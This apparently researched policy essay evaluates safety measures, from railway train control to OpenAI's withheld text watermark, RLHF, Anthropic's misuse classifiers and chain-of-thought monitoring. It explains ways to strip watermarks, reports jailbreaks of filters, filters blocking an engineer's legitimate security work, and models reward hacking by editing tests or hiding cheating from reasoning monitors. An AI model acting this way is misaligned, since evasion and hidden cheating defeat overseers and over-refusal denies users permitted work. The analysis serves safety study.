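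People also died because of the delay. In May 2015 an Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at 106 miles an hour, more than twice the limit, and eight passengers died. Fatal accidents in Washington State in December 2017 and South Carolina in February 2018 happened on lines where PTC was partly installed but not yet working.

On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 miles where the law required it. Nearly 100 railways had worked on it, as owners or tenants of the track, and the federal government had contributed about $3.4 billion in grants and loans.

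Railways also have to keep the system switched on. Crews may disable it to back a train onto a main line through a red signal, and they may not be reminded to turn it back on for several miles. In Spain in 2013, 79 passengers died on a train whose automatic control was off because it had not been working properly. Even when the American system is on, it does not track where the back of a train is, so it has trouble preventing rear-end collisions. The NTSB attributes the system's shortcomings partly to the need for every railway's equipment to work on every other's track.

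### Sound, but worth the cost?

A safety measure can prevent the harm it is meant to prevent and still be a poor use of money. In 2004 the FRA estimated that PTC would prevent between $35 million and $96 million of accident costs a year. Installing it would cost between $1.2 billion and $3.7 billion, and maintaining it between $182 million and $551 million a year. On these figures, maintenance alone would have cost more than PTC saved in accidents. However, the costs included some extras meant to make the railways more efficient, and the FRA had only assumed that the two designs would prevent 85% and 98% of the relevant accidents.

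The same study found much larger benefits outside safety. If PTC let trains run faster and more reliably, customers would save money and some freight would move from lorries to rail, which would make the roads safer. With these effects included, the net benefit to society might be $762 million to $3.9 billion a year, before subtracting the cost of installation. The railways' trade association disputed the assumptions, and the FRA did not endorse the results. Ten years earlier, NTSB officials had warned that if the FRA counted only safety benefits, it might never find in favour of PTC.

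They were right that a fair assessment should count every benefit, but the railways did not build a system that would deliver most of those benefits. To meet the deadline, almost all the railways laid PTC over their existing signals, and the Congressional Research Service expected little or no business benefit from that design. The money therefore bought mostly safety. The FRA estimated that its 2010 rule would cost $13.2 billion in total and produce $674 million in safety benefits, a ratio of about 20 to 1. GAO doubted the precision of both figures but agreed that the costs probably exceeded the benefits.

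The NTSB's own count implies about six deaths a year, so preventing every such accident for 30 years would save about 180 lives. At $15 billion, the system would cost more than $80 million per life saved, not counting maintenance or the injuries and damage avoided. Over the ten years to February 2016, 2,838 people died at level crossings, while 75 rail passengers died from all causes. The Congressional Research Service suggested that sensors at crossings, linked to the same braking system, might save more lives than preventing collisions between trains.

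Averages may understate the danger, because a chlorine leak in a large city could kill far more people than the one at Graniteville. But to close the gap, such disasters would have to raise expected losses about twentyfold. In *Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck*, Ellig and Horney (2016) found almost no consideration of the 2004 study in the hearings and committee reports behind the law. They also note that the NTSB, the leading advocate of PTC, has no duty to weigh costs. They mainly criticize how Congress made its decision, and the evidence supports that criticism.

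Congress made PTC compulsory even though its expected safety benefits were about a twentieth of its cost, while the regulator dropped the table-saw brake, whose expected benefits were several times its cost. Saws injure people one at a time, whereas the Chatsworth crash killed 25 people at once. Two cases cannot prove a rule, but they suggest that a disaster does more to get a safety measure adopted than a good ratio of benefits to costs.

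### The four answers and the grade

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | The 41 railways that the law covers, including the freight companies that own much of the shared track, and Congress or the FRA, which can bind them all. |
| What do they gain or lose? | The railways bear most of a bill of about $15 billion and get little business benefit. Passengers, crews and people who live near the lines gain most of the safety. |
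| How many must act together? | Every company that shares a line, which in practice meant nearly 100 railways. |
| Who can check and enforce? | The FRA, which certifies each system before trains can use it in normal service. |

The grade is C. Federal regulators ordered railways to fit automatic stopping devices as early as 1922, so a body able to enforce such a rule existed long before the Chatsworth crash. But the railways installed positive train control (PTC) across the network only after that crash killed 25 people and Congress passed a law that bound all the railways.

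## OpenAI's unreleased watermark for text

A text watermark is a pattern in a language model's choice of words that readers cannot see but software with the right key can detect. A teacher or a social media platform could use it to check whether a particular model wrote a passage. OpenAI built its own watermark and had it ready by about 2023, but left it switched off. In October 2026 it announced that it would mark ChatGPT's text by default, but only in the European Union, where the law had begun to require it.

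### How the pattern gets into the words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a random draw decides which one comes next. A watermark changes how this draw works. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, set out a method simple enough to follow by hand:

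1. A secret function turns the previous token into a starting number for a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, for example a quarter of all tokens, and a red list.
3. The software raises the score of every green token. In one of the paper's examples, this multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4.
4. The software draws the next token, then starts again with new lists.

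Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", and "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely to come next. If only "grey" is on the green list, its chance rises from 50% to 88%. A few words later, "overcast" may be on the green list instead. The lists make little difference when one word is almost certain to come next. If that word is red, its chance falls only from 99.9% to 99.3%.

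The detector uses the key to rebuild the list for each position and counts the green tokens, so it doesn't need the model. In a passage of 36 tokens, a writer who knew nothing about the lists would pick about nine green ones. A watermarked passage of that length in the paper had 28, which is more than seven standard deviations above that number. The odds of this happening by chance are about 6 in 100 trillion.

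Companies now use methods that favour no word on average. Xiang Li, the first author of the technical report on OpenAI's current watermark, gave a simplified example in an interview with Fan (2026) for *China Science Daily*. Half the possible keys give "warm" a 70% chance and "cold" a 30% chance, and the other half reverse those odds. Across all keys the two words are equally likely, but anyone who knows the key in use can tell which word it favoured. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares the company's method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random, but someone who knew pi could work out where they came from.

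### What weakens it

A detector needs text in which many of the words could have been different. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's results for a detector meant to mistakenly flag 1% of unmarked texts. It found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and in about 95% of passages twice as long. It did much worse on mathematics, where often only one next symbol is correct.

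Editing weakens the watermark more. Fan reports that replacing 10% of the words in a 400-token text with synonyms lowers detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowers it to 17%. Translating the text or having another model rewrite it replaces almost every word, so little of the pattern survives. A user can also evade detection by asking the chatbot to put a symbol between all the words and then deleting the symbols. The software built each list from the symbol before the word, so a detector given only the words will rebuild the wrong lists.

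Kirchenbauer and colleagues were more optimistic. They calculated that the watermark in a 1,000-token text would still be easy to detect after an attacker changed 200 tokens, even if the attacker knew the lists. But they assumed a strict version of the method, in which the model never uses a red token and so may be unable to write "Obama" after "Barack". A watermark strong enough to survive heavy editing tends to make the text worse or less varied.

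Suppose a university checks 1,000 short essays, of which ChatGPT wrote 100. At these error rates, if students haven't edited the ChatGPT essays, the detector flags about 92 of them, along with nine of the 900 that students wrote themselves. If students have swapped a quarter of the words in the ChatGPT essays, it flags only 17 of them and still flags nine of the others, so about a third of the accusations would be false.

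### The debate inside OpenAI

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a working watermark it had not released. According to The Decoder's (2024) summary of the report, staff had discussed the watermark for about two years, and it had been ready for about one. Releasing it was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button". Search Engine Journal reports that internal documents described it as 99.9% effective, although *OpenAI’s unreleased ChatGPT detector* adds that this held only when ChatGPT had written enough new text. OpenAI's previous detector, which did not use a watermark, recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, according to Digital Trends. OpenAI withdrew that detector in 2023.

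In a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people around the world supported a detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal passage quoted in Willison (2024). When OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users the same month, 69% thought such a tool would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

That last answer is close to a direct measurement of d, the business lost to rivals in the adoption condition. If those users each cut their use by a third, ChatGPT would lose about a tenth of its use. People often don't do what they tell a survey they will, so the real loss might have been much smaller. But the question assumed that a rival didn't watermark its text, and a rule that bound every company would remove the part of the loss that comes from users moving to unmarked rivals.

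OpenAI publicly gave other reasons for holding back the watermark. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company said it had put images, audio and video first because people widely consider them riskier. It also said the text watermark withstood small local changes but not translation, rewriting by another model, or having the model insert a symbol between words and then deleting it. OpenAI worried, too, that a watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid.

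This worry has some basis. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, and that Claude's translations carry the mark. Someone who writes an essay in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate it would hand in a fully marked text, while a native speaker who asks only for corrected punctuation would hand in one with almost no watermark. However, this is mainly a reason to be careful about who gets the detector and what they conclude from it. OpenAI could have marked the text and restricted access to the detector, as it chose to do two years later.

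The ease of evasion is a weaker reason not to release the watermark. Brookings says the realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that most AI-generated content can still be identified. Even if a determined cheat can remove the watermark, it would still catch many people who copy and paste.

In 2023, OpenAI and Google were among the companies that promised the White House they would develop ways to show users when content is AI-generated, "such as a watermarking system", according to Columbia Journalism Review. OpenAI developed a watermark but did not release it, so it could say that it had kept the letter of the promise, which is close to nominal adoption.

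### Why Google went ahead

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, deployed a similar method, SynthID-Text. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and puts them through a knockout tournament, in which the key determines which token wins each round. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on nearly 20 million responses from Gemini, Google's chatbot. Google served watermarked text to some users and found no statistically significant difference between their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and those of other users. Gemini's text has carried the watermark since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*.

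The Gemini test and OpenAI's survey could both be right. The test measured whether the watermark made the answers worse, while OpenAI asked people how they would react if they knew about a watermark. Users might not notice a watermark but still leave if they learned about it.

The reasons the two companies chose differently are partly guesswork. Google earns most of its money from advertising and could withstand losing some Gemini users, whereas ChatGPT is OpenAI's main product. Google probably also had more to gain, since a company that collects text from the web can use a watermark to keep its own model's output out of its search results or training data. The Journal's headline presented OpenAI's tool as a way to catch students cheating. A watermark doesn't affect students until teachers can detect it, so a company that marks its text without giving teachers a detector has less reason to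 fear losing student users. Google kept its watermark on for about two years while ChatGPT and Claude had none, so any loss of users was evidently tolerable.

### Marking becomes a legal duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, though Foxxe Labs says an amendment to the Act introduced a later deadline of December 2026. Anthropic describes a transition period for models launched before August. The Act exempts tools that only help with standard editing, which partly addresses OpenAI's worry about people who use AI to polish their English. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

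The European Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July, DLA Piper (2026) reports. About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice that describes how companies can comply. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Information Age. Information Age also mentions an exception for very short text.

The companies have responded in different ways:

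| Company | Text watermark in late 2026 | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text, in Gemini since 2024 | Not only in the EU |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text, in models launched since 2 August 2026, with older models to follow | Worldwide |
| OpenAI | Its own method, textGrain, announced on 5 October 2026 | ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU; optional elsewhere for customers who build on its models |

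Anthropic marks text everywhere because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark by region. TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* quoted a prediction that Claude would start "hemorrhaging customers" as a result. OpenAI did limit its watermark by region, which it said gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", Rijo reports. The choice also fits the 2023 survey, since OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only where the law also binds its rivals.

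OpenAI has been more willing to mark other media. It added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and it offers the public a tool for checking both (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). Only researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves can use its text detector. This caution is reasonable, because a public detector could lead to false accusations and would let cheats edit a text until the mark disappeared. But a teacher in Lyon still cannot check an essay. Even a teacher with access to every company's detector would have to try them one by one, because each company's key works only on that company's text. A study for the European Commission (2026) lists a unified way of detecting all providers' marks among the requirements it draws from the Act.

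The Act requires marking to be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible, so a company could adopt watermarking in name only. It could choose a weak watermark, keep the detector to itself and still argue that it complies.

California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio that their systems generate and to offer a free detection tool, but it does not cover text. A 2025 amendment moved the act's start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the European duty.

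Neither law reaches everyone who can generate text. The watermark is part of the software that draws each token, so people who download a model and run it on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

### The four answers and the grade

| Question | Before August 2026 | Since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Each developer, if it chooses to. | Every provider that serves the EU. Elsewhere, each developer still chooses. |
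| What do they gain or lose? | A developer gains little and may lose users to unmarked rivals. | In the EU, a developer loses little to its large rivals, which must mark their text too, and it avoids a fine. |
| How many must act together? | One can act alone, as Google did. To cover most AI-written text, all the popular chatbots must. | The same, but the law now moves the large providers together in the EU. |
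| Who can check and enforce? | Nobody. The promise to the White House carried no penalty. | National regulators and the Commission's AI Office, which can generate text themselves and ask the company to show that its detector recognises it. |

The grade is C both before and after the laws. Google showed that one company can accept the drawbacks of watermarking on its own, but OpenAI, which had the most popular chatbot and a working tool, did not release the tool until a rule applied to its competitors. The EU now has such a rule for text, but OpenAI still leaves the watermark off by default elsewhere.

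## Training on human feedback, and filters against misuse

Table-saw makers, railways and OpenAI each held back a safety measure that would have cost them more than it earned. If the four questions are useful, they should also help identify measures that companies will adopt without a rule requiring them. AI companies have adopted at least two such measures. They train their models on people's judgements of their answers, which makes the product better. Some also run filters that block dangerous requests, which makes the product slightly worse for customers.

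### How feedback training works

A language model that has only learned to predict text doesn't reliably follow instructions. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, for a story in French about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) corrects this by rewarding answers that people prefer. Researchers used it on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to language. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI and about 40 contractors used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

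1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set contained about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons between pairs.
3. The researchers trained another model, the reward model, to predict these comparisons. It gives every answer a score.
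4. The language model practised on about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored its answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

The gap between two answers' scores represents the chance that a contractor prefers the higher-scoring one. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

A model trained only to maximize the score might learn to give strange answers that the reward model overrates. The researchers therefore rewarded r − β log(p/p₀), where r is the score, p is the model's current probability of giving the answer, and p₀ is its probability of giving that answer after step 1. They set β, the strength of the penalty, at 0.02. If an answer has become a million times as likely since step 1, the penalty lowers its score by about 0.28.

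### A small tax and a large gain

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. People who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 did so 41% of the time.

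Training the largest InstructGPT model on human feedback took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Jan Leike guessed that the development tax was higher, at 5–20%, but that is still small compared with a hundredfold increase in model size.

There was also a performance tax. The 175-billion-parameter model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests after feedback training, and the researchers recovered part of the loss:

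| Test (higher is better) | GPT-3 | After feedback training | With original training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2), with worked examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| The same, without examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP), with worked examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| The same, without examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation, with worked examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

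The researchers remedied the problem by continuing to train the model on ordinary text during step 4, using eight times as many passages as practice answers. Strengthening the penalty β did not work, even when they raised it a hundredfold on the smallest model.

Ouyang and colleagues called this good news, because "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". Some results in their table are less encouraging. For example, the model recovered very little on DROP when it was given no examples. But customers mostly used the models for tasks these tests don't measure. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of their use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

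### Does alignment pay for itself?

Some writers use the term "alignment windfall" for a technique that serves both safety and profit, in contrast to an "alignment tax". *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, an essay written in early 2025 for the company AE Studio, uses training on human feedback as its main example. It argues that nearly all the leading developers use it because competition requires it, whether or not they care about alignment. The essay compares alignment with solar power, whose price fell from $100 a watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and which many places now choose because it is cheap.

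The history of feedback training fits this argument well. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes feedback training as a normal stage in turning a text predictor into an assistant. In the adoption condition, b is much larger than c, and d is probably negative, because a developer that omitted feedback training would lose customers to competitors that used it.

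Sceptics reply that companies are paying for answers people like, which is not the same as alignment, and InstructGPT gives them some support. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data, and reversed the order only for the final tests. The resulting models usually obeyed harmful instructions. When the researchers asked for offensive text, the largest InstructGPT model scored 0.40 on an automatic measure of toxicity, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues also warned that a business customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

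Flattery doesn't explain all of this behavior. The researchers thought InstructGPT accepted false premises because its training data contained few of them. Training on human feedback also roughly halved the rate at which it made things up, so people do reward honesty when they can spot a falsehood. Later training has eased the conflict between safety and helpfulness. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

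The sceptics' case is stronger where raters and customers cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good, because a company has little commercial reason to correct errors that nobody notices. The AE Studio essay acknowledges that methods like these are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems. One reader asked whether a government that subsidised alignment could tell it apart from ordinary product improvement, which is difficult when one technique does both.

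### Filters for dangerous requests

Feedback training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but some users still get around these refusals (jailbreaking). A misuse classifier is a separate AI system that blocks dangerous exchanges even when the main model would have answered. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the version Anthropic built to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

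One classifier screens the user's request. Another screens the answer as the model writes it, and estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops. Both classifiers learn from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry but not help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes examples of each kind, and software translates and rephrases them to add variety. If a new danger appears, staff can change the list and generate new examples.

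Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype model protected by filters and offered them up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing, as Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports. A lighter version blocked more than 95% of attacks in an automated test, whereas the model without filters blocked 14%. The lighter version needed 23.7% more computing than the model without filters and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests.

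### How the cost fell

Within a year, Anthropic had a design that needed much less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares it with its predecessors. A probe first screens every exchange, using a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes, so it adds very little computation. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, which evaluates the request and the answer together. Because the probe does not refuse requests itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

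| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused | Serious weaknesses per million test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The design that used the least compute also did best against attackers, but that result is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. Attackers found so few weaknesses in the designs in the last three rows that the differences between them mean little.

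Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that extra computing fell from 23.7% to about 1%, and that wrongly refused requests fell by 87%. The 87% figure favors the new design because it compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 points reported in the 2025 paper. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of requests. The new rate is about a third lower than that, and the rest of the reported fall probably comes from different settings and training.

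### What cheaper filters did for adoption

Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). It built them to meet its own published promises about dangerous capabilities. Low compute use was not the reason, since the release came three months after Anthropic published the 23.7% figure and well before it had the design that needs little extra compute. The earlier improvement, from the prototype to the lighter version, probably mattered more to the launch, because a chatbot that often refuses harmless questions is hard to sell.

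The later fall in cost made the filters easier to keep. Suppose a company spends half its revenue on answering users. A filter that adds 23.7% to this cost takes another 12% of revenue, while one that adds 1% takes only 0.5%. With the cheaper filter, losing 2% of customers to false refusals does more damage than the added computing cost.

False refusals then became more common, because Anthropic chose to accept more of them. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity as well as biology, and said at launch that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. At the earlier rate of 0.05% of requests, a session of 20 requests would have had about a 1% chance of triggering a filter. The system sends a blocked request to a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer.

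Anthropic's tests had suggested that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use it for their research. For its successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity and accepted that the filters would block some harmless work.

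A filter can therefore benefit a company by letting it release a powerful model sooner. But this is true only if the company or a government would otherwise block the release. A rival willing to release its model without a filter could do so just as soon. The comparison with solar power also fails here, because people want electricity and so buy cheaper panels, but few customers want a filter on their own requests, even a free one.

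techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) shows how this looks to a customer. Its author, a software engineer, asked Claude to find security problems in a product under the engineer's own control. Claude found one, and then the filters stopped the work. An exemption would have required identity documents and a wait of several working days, with no guarantee of approval. One angry customer is weak evidence of lost business, but someone who is paying to fix a security hole is exactly the kind of customer a company wants to keep.

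### What prompted the filters, and who checks them

OpenAI runs a comparable filter for biology. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a fast classifier first decides whether an exchange concerns biology, and a second one, which uses more computation, examines those that do. OpenAI also strengthened the protections for its Astra model after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The changes included more training to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests and monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorised activity.

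Anthropic has faced more direct pressure. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reported getting past Fable 5's filters to find software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted routine coding more often.

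This heavy penalty probably cost Anthropic more than the computing for its filters. But it followed from one report about one company's models, and it may not have matched the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that governments have no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and has asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Like SawStop, Anthropic would benefit if its competitors had to bear the same cost, though that does not make the request wrong.

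Outsiders can test a filter but cannot easily see whether it is running everywhere. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, the kind of work feedback training depends on. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic searched the transcripts with another model, which marked 1,197 as high risk. Constantin reports that all but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate security tests.

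The public learned of the gap from Anthropic's own risk report, four months after the gap was closed. The disclosure is to the company's credit, but it also means q, the chance that someone else detects a lapse, was very low. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of the report but had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

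### What would make a company drop the filters

The most likely cause is an equally capable model without filters, either sold by a rival or available for anyone to download. Customers tired of false refusals could switch to it, which would raise d. People with bad intentions could also use it, so the filters would prevent less harm, which would lower s. The engineer behind techtipsy argues that this has already happened and that criminals use unprotected models. That is plausible for routine security work, given what weaker models could do in Anthropic's tests. It is less convincing for biology, where Anthropic thinks Fable 5 offered help that an attacker could not find elsewhere.

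A company under pressure would probably loosen its filters before removing them. It could shorten the list of blocked topics or raise the threshold for blocking until the filter blocked little. Outsiders would find this hard to tell from a real improvement, since customers see fewer refusals either way.

### The four answers and the grades

| Question | Feedback training | Misuse filters |
|---|---|---|
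| Who must act? | Each developer. | Each developer whose models could give dangerous help. |
| What do they gain or lose? | A developer gains a product that customers much prefer, for a small share of the cost of training. | A developer pays about 1% more for computing and frustrates some customers. It may be able to release a model sooner, but most of the protection goes to the public. |
| How many must act together? | One. | One can act alone. To keep dangerous help out of reach, every developer of an equally capable model must act, including those that offer models for download. |
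| Who can check and enforce? | Customers, who would notice its absence at once. | Outside researchers can test a filter, and the US government has acted on one such test. Nobody outside the company can routinely see where the filter is switched off. |

Feedback training gets an A because developers use it to sell a better product and need no rule to keep using it. Filters get a B. Anthropic adopted them when they were still expensive and has kept them despite complaints. But the export controls of June 2026 were a response to one incident, and no permanent check would stop a company from quietly loosening its filters.

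## Keeping a model's written reasoning readable

Besides screening for people who want dangerous help, a developer needs to notice when its own model does something nobody asked for, such as faking a test result. The leading models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so another AI system can read that text and raise an alarm. A developer gives up little by keeping the text readable today, but could give up much more if models that reason mostly without words turn out to be stronger.

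### What the text reveals

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes while it works on a problem. When training such models, developers usually reward the result and don't grade the text, so nothing directly pushes the text to look innocent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that models have written "Let's hack" before cheating on a task, and that another model explained a payment with "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

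Models sometimes write down reasoning when they don't need to, but on hard problems they have to. A language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upwards through the stack. To bring a result back to the bottom for more work, the model must write it down as a token. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation, and a problem takes 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before. The model needs ten passes, so it has to write down at least nine intermediate results. Real models don't divide work this neatly, but they have the same kind of limit. The tokens could in principle form a code that no person understands, but models learn from human writing and mostly use words in their ordinary sense.

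Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, monitored OpenAI's o3-mini for attempts to cheat on programming tasks to earn its reward. They found that reading the model's reasoning can detect cheating far better than watching only its actions and outputs. GPT-4o, a weaker model, could do this monitoring, so the monitor does not need to be as capable as the model it watches.

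A harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that a model is safe. The model may have done the incriminating part of its reasoning without writing it down, and some dangerous actions need little reasoning at all.

### What Korbak and colleagues asked for

About 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, wrote the 2025 paper. They asked developers to test how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, and to publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. They also asked developers to consider the scores when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. For example, if readability falls during training, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model. A developer that chose a design with unreadable reasoning would explain the choice in the system card.

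Under this duty, developers must weigh the loss but may accept it. Korbak and colleagues thought that grading the reasoning might sometimes be justified, if it made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor. They also wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit their employers to anything. This flexibility and lack of commitment made the paper easier to sign. But a company could publish a falling score, say that it was concerned and release the model anyway, while still doing most of what they asked.

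### The temptation to tidy the text

A model's raw reasoning can embarrass its developer by being rambling, offensive or legally awkward, and the developer could respond by training the model to write something shorter and more polite. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users partly to avoid this pressure. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says the main purpose was to protect the text from supervision and a secondary one was to prevent other developers from training on it. The secondary purpose is commercial, so OpenAI is likely to keep hiding the reasoning, though it may not keep protecting it from supervision.

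Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning may remove the evidence of bad behaviour without changing the behaviour. For example, a model learning to program might write that it will edit the tests instead of fixing the code. If the developer penalises sentences like that, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The second option also keeps the reward for passing the tests, so training may well favour it.

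Developers can create the same pressure unintentionally. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can also change the reasoning. If the people who rate answers can see the reasoning, their opinion of it affects the reward. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another cause. A company could therefore follow a rule against grading the reasoning and still make the reasoning less informative.

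### The temptation to do without words

Each token a model writes carries little information compared with the network's internal state. A token is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, which can carry at most about 17 bits, whereas the internal state consists of thousands of numbers. A design that passes those numbers on directly, or works on them for longer before writing anything, might reason better or need fewer tokens.

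One such design, called recurrent depth, runs the same layers several times for each token. If the 100-layer model in the example ran its layers twice, it would need five passes and only four written results. If it ran them ten times, it could do all 1,000 steps without writing anything down.

In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* collects the reactions, many of them alarmed. Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the model still has to write down its longer reasoning. Some critics withdrew their strongest claims but still worried about future models, because a developer that keeps its models shallow will fall behind if greater depth works better. Alex Mallen, one of the critics, also argued that returning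 to models that think in natural language would be very costly for companies.

### Promises and lapses

By late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss in their system cards how easy their models' reasoning was to monitor, according to the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. Pachocki writes that since o1-preview OpenAI has also "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process".

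The rule has become harder to apply because models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges. Pachocki says this blurs the boundary the company wants to preserve.

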